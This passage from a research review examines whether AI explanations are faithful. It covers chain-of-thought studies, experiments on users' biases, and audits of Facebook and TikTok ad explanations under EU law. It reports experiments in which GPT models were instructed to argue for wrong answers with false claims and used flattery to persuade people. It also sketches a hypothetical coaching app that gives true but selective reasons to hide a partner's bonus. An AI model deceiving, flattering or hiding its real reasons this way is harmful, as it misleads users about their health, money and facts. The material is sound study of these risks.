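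Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the unexpected behaviour they had found in everyday conversations. Two Qwen models explained their own behaviour, and five other models used the explanations to predict which edits to the prompt would change it. The explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that the tasks may account for the difference between this result and that of Mayne and colleagues. A medical question in Mayne and colleagues' datasets lists about ten facts, and an explanation can identify the ones that matter. In a long conversation, the cause can be anything from a word to the order of a list. Karvonen and colleagues had also deliberately chosen puzzling cases.

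Users probably ask for explanations most often when a reply puzzles them, so the negative result is more worrying than an average over routine questions would suggest. Both experiments, however, used language models as the readers. Hong and Roth's human participants predicted GPT-4's answers better when they saw its explanations, but nobody has given people the harder test, which involves unexpected behaviour in long conversations.

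### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought cannot explain an answer unless separate evidence shows that the model used that reasoning. They set four conditions. Reversing any step must change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on a hidden cause. The text must include every critical factor. The reasoning should also be sound, though they relax this condition because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

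Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for adding numbers of roughly those sizes. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and that method works, but the explanation would give a reader a false idea of how the model adds.

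Barez and colleagues think the design of language models makes such gaps likely. A model carries out many calculations at once, but a sequence of sentences can describe only one at a time. The model may also have several ways of reaching the same answer, so that deleting a step from its chain of thought makes no difference. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

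Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They ran the cue test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80 per cent of the texts did not mention the cue. They then applied two other tests to those texts.

The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model had been using the chain of thought. More than 20 per cent of the chains of thought passed this test in many of the settings, and up to 60 per cent did in one. The second test alters the model so that it "unlearns" one step of the reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half the chains of thought that the researchers could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. The researchers also found that a cue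 could influence the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for the same question. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one out of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model left him out of the others for brevity. But a user normally sees only one chain of thought, and a model that mentioned him in just one out of eight would have an 88 per cent chance of mentioning him at least once in 16 independent attempts. When the cue was data tags or a visual pattern, extra attempts did little to raise the chance of a mention.

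The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters to a researcher deciding whether the text is worth studying, but it matters less to a user if the missing reason was the decisive one. Suppose a model reads the professor's opinion and then writes a faulty calculation that leads to B. The answer may depend on the calculation, since the model might return to C without it. The text would then pass the three-dots test, but the user would still think the model had reached B by calculation alone.

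The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not require them to describe every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues favour continuing to use chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models, but they object to people relying on them without testing them. They estimate that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought made claims about a method or its safety that would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful. A language model did most of the classification, using excerpts.

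Barez and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that a model may need its chain of thought to solve a difficult problem, in which case the text is part of how it reaches the answer. They accept this for some tasks, and conclude that researchers should test faithfulness task by task. Another is that the standard is unfair because people also make up reasons for their decisions after the fact. They reply that in important matters we check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that researchers can inspect the inside of a model in a way that nobody may inspect a person's mind.

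#### Sarkar's case against the word

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects to presenting a model's account of its own answer as an explanation. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces its reply in the same way as any other text, by predicting one word or part of a word after another. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to the training data, internal settings or activity behind the first answer, so it cannot report on them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together does not help, because the explanation still has no special connection to how the model produced the answer.

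Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He considers it a dark pattern to show one to a user who expects an explanation. Instead, a chatbot could state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against its answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right. A model can help with that even if it cannot explain why it wrote the formula.

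Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations that a user requests after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the three-dots test shows that the answer sometimes depends on it. Mayne and colleagues' finding that models explain themselves slightly better than other models do also counts against Sarkar's argument, but not decisively, because a model that tends to give weight to a patient's age may also tend to write about age, even if its explanation isn't based on what it did in a particular case.

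Sarkar also gives too much credit to the "true" explanations he uses as a contrast. His examples include LIME and SHAP, whose results depend on settings that the provider chooses.

His distinction between judging an answer and learning its cause is still useful. Suppose the coaching app used a language model with a system prompt instructing it to favour the partner's plans. The model might write that low-carbohydrate dinners usually lower evening glucose, and the user could ask a dietitian whether that argument was sound. The user would be mistaken only if she took the argument as the reason the app had recommended the plan, and a heading such as "Why we chose this for you" would encourage her to do so.

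## Experiments on users' biases and on conversation

Users can form false beliefs because a provider hides its real reasons or a language model misstates them, but also because of their own psychology and the way an interaction develops. Experiments have tested confirmation bias and conversation fairly directly, but there is less evidence on goal-overvaluation, the tendency to discount the risks of reaching a goal one badly wants.

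### Explanations that fit what people believe

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked whether an AI's explanations change people's beliefs about the world, and whether the change lasts once the AI is gone. In their first experiment, 607 people played an investment game for real money. Each player started a round with 10 units and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower was. The player could keep the 10 units or invest them, which returned 20 units if the borrower chose to repay and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

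Players first judged ten borrowers without help. They then judged 20 new ones with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group also saw LIME explanations, in which coloured bars showed how much each trait contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without help. Players got no results along the way, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

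According to the bars, competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, while agreeableness hardly mattered. Players already treated competitiveness and patience this way, but they had given agreeableness more weight than any other trait. While they could see the bars, they adjusted how they judged all three traits to match. Afterwards, they kept the extra weight on competitiveness and patience but went back to relying on agreeableness. Players who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change on any trait.

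The explanations also made people worse at the game. The table shows how often players made the more profitable choice.

| Stage | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After the help ended | 62.7% | 56.5% |

While players had help, the loss came mainly from highly competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for players who saw only the prediction. The model's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so these players were in effect counting it twice.

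The game alone is weak evidence of confirmation bias. The traits on which the explanations agreed with the players also had the longest bars, and the trait on which the explanations disagreed with them had almost no bar, so players may have just remembered the long bars better. Bauer and colleagues also had to infer players' beliefs from their investments, since they never asked players what they thought of each trait.

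Their second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 experts from the German property industry estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added or took away, and how sure they were. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards, they used the sliders again.

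The experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if it matched the belief on whether the feature raised or lowered the price. The table shows how much an expert's later belief increased for every extra €100 in the explanation, as implied by the paper's regression results.

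| Expert's earlier belief | Explanation contradicts it | Explanation confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Held with low confidence | €34 | €45 |
| Held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

When the experts were confident in a belief, an explanation that confirmed it influenced them about three times as much as one that contradicted it. The difference was not statistically significant for beliefs they held with low confidence.

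Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, by the rules of probability, people should give an explanation the same weight whether or not they agree with it. That standard may be too strict, since an estate agent has some reason to doubt a model that contradicts what she has seen in hundreds of sales. Her caution is sensible if her belief is true, but if it is false, she will discount explanations that contradict it and become more confident in her mistake whenever one agrees.

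#### Whether the change carries over

At the end of the experiment, each expert priced one flat without any help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In the earlier explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €650 to the price per square metre and a low share took off about €610.

| Green voters in the Chemnitz district | Had no help earlier | Had seen predictions | Had seen explanations |
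|---|---|---|---|
| Low share | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High share | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations therefore valued the flats in Green districts almost €3,000 higher than the other flats, more than twice the difference the explanations had shown for Frankfurt and Cologne. In the other groups the gap was about €500, but in opposite directions. The effect came mainly from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters.

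These averages are based on few people, because each expert priced only one Chemnitz flat, and the result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The experiment is good evidence that people apply what they learn from an explanation to cases where nobody has checked that it holds, but the explanations did not make the Chemnitz estimates significantly less accurate.

An AI's agreement with its user affects trust even without an explanation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement.

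### Strengthening a bias or failing to correct it

If a user is still biased after reading an explanation, the explanation may have strengthened her bias or merely failed to remove it. The investment game, which included a group without explanations, produced an example of each.

Players were wary of very competitive borrowers from the start, and the explanations strengthened this suspicion. At the end of the game, players who had seen explanations invested in 44.7 per cent of these borrowers, compared with 54.7 per cent for players who had seen only predictions. The explanations merely failed to correct players' mistake about agreeableness. Players gave it about as much weight at the end as at the beginning, whether or not they had seen explanations.

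The difference matters when deciding what to do about a bias. Users would be better off without an explanation that strengthens the bias, but removing one that only fails to correct it would gain nothing, and the provider would have to add something instead.

An explanation can strengthen a bias even if nobody intends it to, as in the game, where the bars showed every player the same model. To exploit a bias, the provider has to choose the explanation based on what the user already believes. The coaching app could do this by asking new users what they think causes their high readings. It could then tell one user that the low-carbohydrate plan suits her because her evening glucose is high, and another that it suits her because she has been less active this week. Both reasons might be true, and neither user would learn about the partner's bonus.

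Bauer and colleagues describe how explanations that accidentally strengthen users' biases might divide people. Suppose a hiring system occasionally shows that being a woman counted against an applicant. Recruiters who already think women are less productive may take this as proof, while other recruiters ignore it. The two groups would then disagree more than before, even though they saw the same explanations. This is a prediction from the experiments, which did not involve recruiters.

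In 2023, Ha and Kim tested ways to reduce confirmation bias in people who use AI with explanations. They combined four debiasing strategies with three types of explanation, and each participant saw one combination. Giving people information in advance reduced the bias. This fits the property experts' results, since people seem to learn more even-handedly from an explanation before they have firmly made up their minds.

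Ha and Kim also found that people trusted the system more with text explanations than with visual ones, and that text was especially useful to people who decided quickly. A provider that switched from charts to text for this reason might gain trust without making its users less biased.

### Wanting the goal

Older research in psychology supports Carli and colleagues' idea of goal-overvaluation. In her 1990 case for *motivated reasoning*, Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion tend to look for reasons that support it, but can believe it only if they find reasons that seem respectable to them. An AI's explanation could provide such a reason.

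In 2000, Finucane and others reported that telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimates of its risks, although the information did not mention risks. People seem to judge something as both more useful and safer if they feel good about it, even though a very effective treatment, for example, can also be very dangerous.

The app's sentence suggests a benefit to the user, since a plan recommended "because your evening glucose is high" will presumably lower it. By Finucane's account, she might then think low blood sugar less likely than if the app had given no reason. The sentence would both leave out the risk and make it seem smaller. By Kunda's account, it would also give her a medical reason for something she already wanted to do.

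However, this application to AI explanations is an inference, because Kunda and Finucane did not study them and the experiments on explanations in this section did not ask people to estimate a danger.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. The 238 participants filled in questionnaires and played a simulated investment game, then read predictions about how they would behave as investors and how well they would do. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, but all were made up. The half of participants who got favourable predictions rated them as significantly more valid, reliable, useful and personal than the half who got unfavourable ones did.

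People may have believed the favourable predictions because they wanted them to be true (motivated reasoning) or because the predictions matched what they already believed (confirmation bias), since many people think they are fairly good with money. Lee's comparison of favourable and unfavourable predictions cannot separate the two. The predictions also came without the kind of explanation that the app gives.

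A direct test would use people who inject insulin. Researchers could ask them how much they want lower readings, then show one group the recommendation alone and another the recommendation with its reason. Everyone would estimate the chance of low blood sugar in the following week. If the reason lowered these estimates, and did so most for the people who most wanted lower readings, that would be good evidence of goal-overvaluation. A third group could see the reason and a warning about insulin, to test whether the warning undoes the effect.

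### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI system is from repeated conversations with it. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

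In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. Its arguments for wrong answers were therefore deceptive explanations, and the real reason it defended any answer was an instruction that participants could not see. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

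The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how often each group adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

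The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, so these figures are higher than they would be for firmer beliefs. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated from the students' confidence that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

With feedback, people became warier of the bad assistant. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth. The rate rose to 61 per cent in the fifth, probably because the students were less confident on that question. Without feedback, there was no systematic change across conversations. Fan and colleagues likewise saw only a slight fall in trust over repeated questions.

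A third experiment, with 420 students, made the assistant's task harder. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the assistant always defended the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. For some students, they also replaced the conversation with a *hint*, a single message that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason.

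| Record and feedback | Persuaded by conversation | Persuaded by hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, without feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, without feedback | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48 per cent of the students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, on the advice of an assistant that had already been wrong four times. With an assistant that had made no mistakes, 38 per cent did so, but the difference is not statistically significant.

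#### How trust begins

People's trust in the assistant was high from the beginning, and they lost it only when feedback showed them that the assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out cautious and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, some of the 263 participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a human advisor. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent.

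People therefore seem to bring a first impression of language models with them, probably from using other chatbots. This differs from an order effect, in which the impression depends on whether a user sees a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. To test for an order effect, Jones and colleagues would have had to compare an assistant that starts well and gets worse with one that makes the same mistakes at the start and then improves, which they did not do.

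Students who had received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet they followed it 61 per cent of the time in their last conversation. A provider that surveyed its users would see that they distrusted the system but miss that most of them still did what it suggested.

The students were less sure why it was wrong. On average, they gave 5.7 out of 7 to the idea that it had made mistakes or had incorrect information, and 5.9 to the idea that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. A user who thinks an assistant is ignorant about physics might still trust it about money, but one who suspects a hidden instruction has reason to distrust it about everything. The students may also have been more suspicious than ordinary users, because the consent form had told them the study involved some deception.

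The experiments have other limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. Someone with money or health at stake might check more carefully. But people often ask chatbots about things they cannot easily check, and they may not learn for months whether advice about diet or a career was good.

### Whether conversation helps

Carli and colleagues prefer explanations that respond to the user's questions and counterarguments. The third experiment gives some support for this, but also some reason to worry. In the first four conversations, among students who got no feedback, the assistant won 81 per cent of disagreements when it defended the right answer and 48 per cent when it defended the wrong one. Hints succeeded about equally often whether they were right (25 per cent) or wrong (32 per cent). Talking to the assistant helped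 students tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also led them to accept more wrong answers than the hints did.

Unlike the hints, the conversations included both reasons and an exchange of messages, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to the exchange itself. Measuring that would require another group of participants who read the assistant's argument as a fixed text, like the explanations in most XAI experiments.

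Conversation lets users challenge a false argument until it breaks down. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and people had to say on which day it reached half its final size. The answer is day nine, and when the assistant had to defend day five, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Across all four experiments, the language models conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one.

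This protection may be weaker with newer models. GPT-5 never conceded in the 702 conversations of the fourth experiment. The researchers had removed the questions that led to the most concessions, including the one about sourdough, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 per cent of its conversations about wrong answers to the remaining questions.

People's confidence mattered too. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the models could switch people who were 50 per cent sure of their answer to a wrong answer almost as easily as to a right one. Among people who were 90 per cent sure, the models persuaded about 77 per cent of those who had been wrong and 60 per cent of those who had been right.

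A language model can therefore persuade many people to give up a firm but mistaken belief, whereas the property experts had learned little from explanations that contradicted them. Perhaps the experts had better reasons to be confident, or perhaps a number next to "balcony" is easier to dismiss than an argument from an assistant that answers objections. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these is right.

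#### Flattery

The researchers also had a language model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations, and flattery predicted success better than most. When an assistant's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that she would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high, after controlling for the length of her first message and whether it expressed disagreement. None of the other tactics they examined in the opening message made a significant difference.

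This does not prove that flattery works, because the researchers did not assign it at random. An assistant may flatter people who already seem friendly or open to its view. Persuasion does not depend on flattery either. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 per cent of its conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but it was still much more persuasive than the human advisors.

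Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more difficult to persuade. Those who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability had answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no more difficult to persuade than others.

### Questions that make users feel understood

Assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before recommending anything. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how such questions affect the way people check the answer. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its answer to the replies. For the rest, it answered at once, and the researchers' software picked the preferences at random.

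Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. In one task, a person needed a smart lock installed within a week. If she said she wanted to install it herself, the faulty answer recommended a lock that she could install but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

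| Measure | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the assistant's answer and were more willing to accept it, whether or not it contained an error. They also felt that the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it, but their general trust in it was no higher.

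Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the tailored answers fitted people's preferences better. Zheng and colleagues found that acceptance of the paragraph containing the error rose from 57 to 66 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

A comparison among the people who had answered questions gives stronger evidence. They accepted 60 per cent of the faulty answers when the error was on a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it was on another subject. They also described the error less often when they had discussed the subject (23 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent). People might have rejected an answer because the assistant had ignored one of their preferences, but that would not explain why they found the error more often when it was on a subject they had not discussed.

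The assistant in this experiment tailored its recommendations, and Zheng and colleagues did not test explanations separately. Hunter's cycling chatbot did tailor its arguments to people's concerns, but it had only a small effect on their views.

Still, the result suggests how a coaching app could make its user less careful without telling her anything false. The app might ask how many carbohydrates she would like to eat at dinner and, when she says "very few", recommend the low-carbohydrate plan "because your evening glucose is high and you prefer fewer carbohydrates". Both reasons are true, and she supplied the second herself. Because the app asked about carbohydrates, she could easily assume it had also considered what her answer meant for her insulin dose.

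## Audits of products and the duty to explain

Auditors usually cannot look inside a company's product, so they control one of its inputs, such as an ad's targeting or an account's activity, and check whether the product's explanation matches it.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Facebook users can click on an ad to ask why they are seeing it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), tested these explanations by becoming advertisers. They asked 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and the explanation for each. Then they bought ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice and aimed them at the same people. Because they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a full explanation would contain.

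An advertiser could combine attributes, for example to target people who liked both video games and photography. It could also exclude people with a certain attribute or upload a list of customers' phone numbers. The explanations usually had two parts. The first stated one reason as fact, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second listed other reasons that might apply, such as the user's age and location.

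The researchers ran 135 ad campaigns, of which 96 reached at least one person with the extension. In 79 of these, they targeted two or three attributes at once. Every user who saw the ads had all the targeted attributes, but no explanation mentioned more than one.

Facebook's choice of attribute seemed to follow fixed rules. Among attributes of the same kind, the explanation gave the most common one. When the researchers targeted people interested in video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. Among attributes of different kinds, demographic facts took priority, followed by interests, the advertiser's own customer list, and finally behaviour. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often considered behaviour more sensitive than demographic facts, so these rules tended to hide the reasons users might care about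 most.

The rules also let advertisers choose their own explanation. A lender that wants to reach people interested in gambling could also require an interest in music. It would lose few of them, and the explanation would mention music instead of gambling. Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could hide its real criteria by also requiring that people use Facebook on a mobile device, which about two billion do. By their own ranking, however, this would hide only other behaviours, because device use is itself a behaviour. They present the trick as a risk and do not report any advertiser using it.

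The explanations also never mentioned exclusions in the three campaigns where the researchers tested them. This makes an exclusion almost impossible for users to discover, because people who see the ad are not told that others were excluded, and the excluded people never get the ad they would need to click on to see an explanation.

In 65 campaigns, the researchers did not specify a location, but every explanation still said that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a certain place, which was always the user's current location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect because the explanations said only that the location might be a reason. They do not think Facebook misled people on purpose, and suspect that its software filled in the user's current location when the advertiser left it blank.

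The campaigns prove that the explanations suggested a criterion nobody had used, but they cannot show why Facebook designed the explanations that way or what users believed, because the researchers did not ask users. Some users may have taken the location as a real reason, while others may have noticed the word "may" or never clicked on the explanation.

Only 14 people received explanations for the researchers' own ads. One example is enough to prove that Facebook's explanations could be incomplete, but a sample this small is weak evidence of how often they were incomplete across the site.

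Facebook also had a page listing the interests and other attributes it had inferred about each user. The extension collected 9,929 of the page's reasons for listing particular interests, and 97 per cent were vague. For example, a user might learn that she had liked a Facebook page related to an interest, but not which one. For 24 of the 35 users, some attributes appeared in ad explanations but never in the list, so users could not rely on it as a full record.

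When advertisers used information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, the explanation named the broker but not the information. A user might learn that an ad relied on data from the broker Acxiom, but not that the advertiser had selected people by income. According to Quartz, Facebook stopped offering brokers' data to advertisers after the study came out. This ended one kind of hidden targeting but did not make the explanations more complete.

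All these explanations covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's own software also helped decide who saw an ad, by running an auction among the advertisers competing for each user's attention. Andreou and colleagues did not study that part, which has since become more important.

### Facebook after the move to AI targeting

Facebook's owner, Meta, now offers tools called Advantage+ that let advertisers leave most of the targeting to AI. Advertisers no longer have to name interests or age groups, because Meta's models choose the audience based on people's browsing, past purchases and reactions to ads. In 2023, Meta added a section to its ad explanations that lists which of the user's activities influenced the choice of ad.

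In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied the explanations after these changes. They collected 3,868 ads from 201 people in early 2024 and picked out those for local services, such as property listings and events. They expected the explanations for these ads to mention a specific place or something the user had done. Instead, 67 per cent gave only generic facts, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Another 17 per cent mentioned an interest, and 16 per cent mentioned activity such as visiting the advertiser's website.

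The paper describes the generic explanations as unfaithful, but its evidence is less direct than that of the 2018 study. Castleman and Korolova compared the explanations with the content of the ads because they did not know how advertisers had targeted those ads. A local business might have asked for adults anywhere in the country and left the rest to Meta's models. The explanation would then correctly describe the advertiser's choices but omit the model that picked this particular user. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that they cannot tell which ads used Advantage+. They also give no separate results for the new section on users' activity, which may have supplied some of the missing information.

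An explanation should also help users change what they see. Facebook lets users choose "See less" for a topic. Castleman and Korolova tested this option by asking a random half of the participants to choose it for either parenting or body weight control. The table shows the share of ads on the topic, with each loosely related ad counted as half an ad.

| Topic and group | Before | One week after the choice |
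|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no change to settings | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Body weight control, no change to settings | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Body weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |

Some of the increases probably occurred because the researchers had asked people who saw no ads on their topic to visit relevant companies' websites.

Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, because neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. But on both topics, people who chose "See less" ended up with a smaller share of related ads than people who did not. The researchers collected only seven or eight ads per person in each round, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the control clearly did not stop the ads. Most explanations for the remaining ads were generic, so someone who clicked to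 find out why she was still seeing diet ads would usually have learned only that she was an adult in the United States.

### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

TikTok said it introduced explanations for individual videos to help people understand why it had recommended each one (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*). In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these explanations using *sockpuppets*, which are accounts operated by software, so the researchers had a complete record of what each account had done.

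TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. This error is more basic than Facebook's omissions, because the statement is false however the recommendation system works. A real user might not notice, since few people remember everything they have commented on.

The 34 per cent figure is for one account and one reason, so it does not mean that a third of all TikTok's explanations were false. But Mousavi and colleagues report that many explanations did not fit what their accounts had done. They also found that the explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason may well be true, but it would apply equally to thousands of videos that TikTok did not recommend.

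Comparing an explanation with an account's history can show that the stated reason is false, but it can't show that the reason affected the recommendation. Suppose a user has commented on one cooking video. TikTok could then give "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for every cooking video it recommends, and an auditor would find no contradiction, even if the system selected videos based only on how long people watched. To find out whether comments mattered, an auditor could run two accounts identically, except for commenting from only one, and compare their recommendations. This would resemble the cue tests on language models.

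The mismatch does not show that TikTok meant to deceive anyone. A software fault could have produced the false reason, or TikTok might have used the phrase loosely for any sign of interest in similar videos. The mismatch also does not show that users believed the explanations, because the audit tested sockpuppets rather than people. To find out, an auditor would have to show people the same explanations and ask what they thought had caused the recommendations.

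These studies of Facebook and TikTok do not cover shopping assistants or other chatbots. A chatbot can word its reasons differently in every conversation, so an auditor could not simply sort them into a few standard phrases. The findings may also be out of date, since both companies can change their explanations at any time.

### Laws that require explanations

Several laws require companies to explain automated decisions or recommendations. The table summarises five of the main duties.

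| Duty | When it applies | What the company must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, on request |
| Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Ads on online platforms | The main parameters that determined who would see the ad |
| Article 27 of the Digital Services Act | Recommendations on online platforms | The main parameters of the recommendation system |
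| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific reasons |

A law could require explanations to be faithful, or merely understandable. A company can meet the second requirement with a clear account of reasons it did not use. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European think tank on regulation, points out that the two aims can also conflict, since simplifying an explanation means leaving things out. It adds that the GDPR's transparency rules have sometimes led companies to comply formally without helping anyone understand.

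CERRE recommends judging whether an explanation is "meaningful" by its purpose and audience. It suggests several measures, including users' satisfaction, trust and understanding. But satisfaction and trust mainly reflect how plausible an explanation seems, so a regulator that relied on them could approve the explanations most likely to mislead.

### The credit score that did not match the refusal

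The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered an apparently false explanation in the case of a woman known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as too low. She asked the agency how it had reached this result.

The agency gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. But the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so the Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the explanation was "contrary to the facts".

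The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert's list included the data the agency had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, and the value the agency had given each factor. To let CK check the explanation, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that they must be given an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had given CK, it had to explain how it had reached the real one. A plausible but invented explanation would therefore breach the rule.

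The explanation must also be understandable. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and clear enough, and that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a decision. The GDPR therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and clear, but the court did not say in this judgment how much a company may simplify an explanation before it stops being faithful.

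The judgment also says that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, and Brughmans and colleagues showed that a provider can nearly always find a correct one that leaves out a particular input. If CK's sex had lowered her score, the agency might have told her only that she would have passed with a different address. But the CJEU also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. That ought to rule out a counterfactual that leaves out her sex, unless the agency separately discloses that it used her sex.

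#### Who checks the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to verify an explanation. It reasoned that a company could otherwise give a false explanation, making the right worthless. The CJEU confirmed that the explanation must describe what really happened, but it did not require the company to give CK everything she would need to check it herself.

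Companies often object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that such a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that a country cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot tell whether the company picked a convenient one. Giving the disputed information to an authority or court addresses part of this problem.

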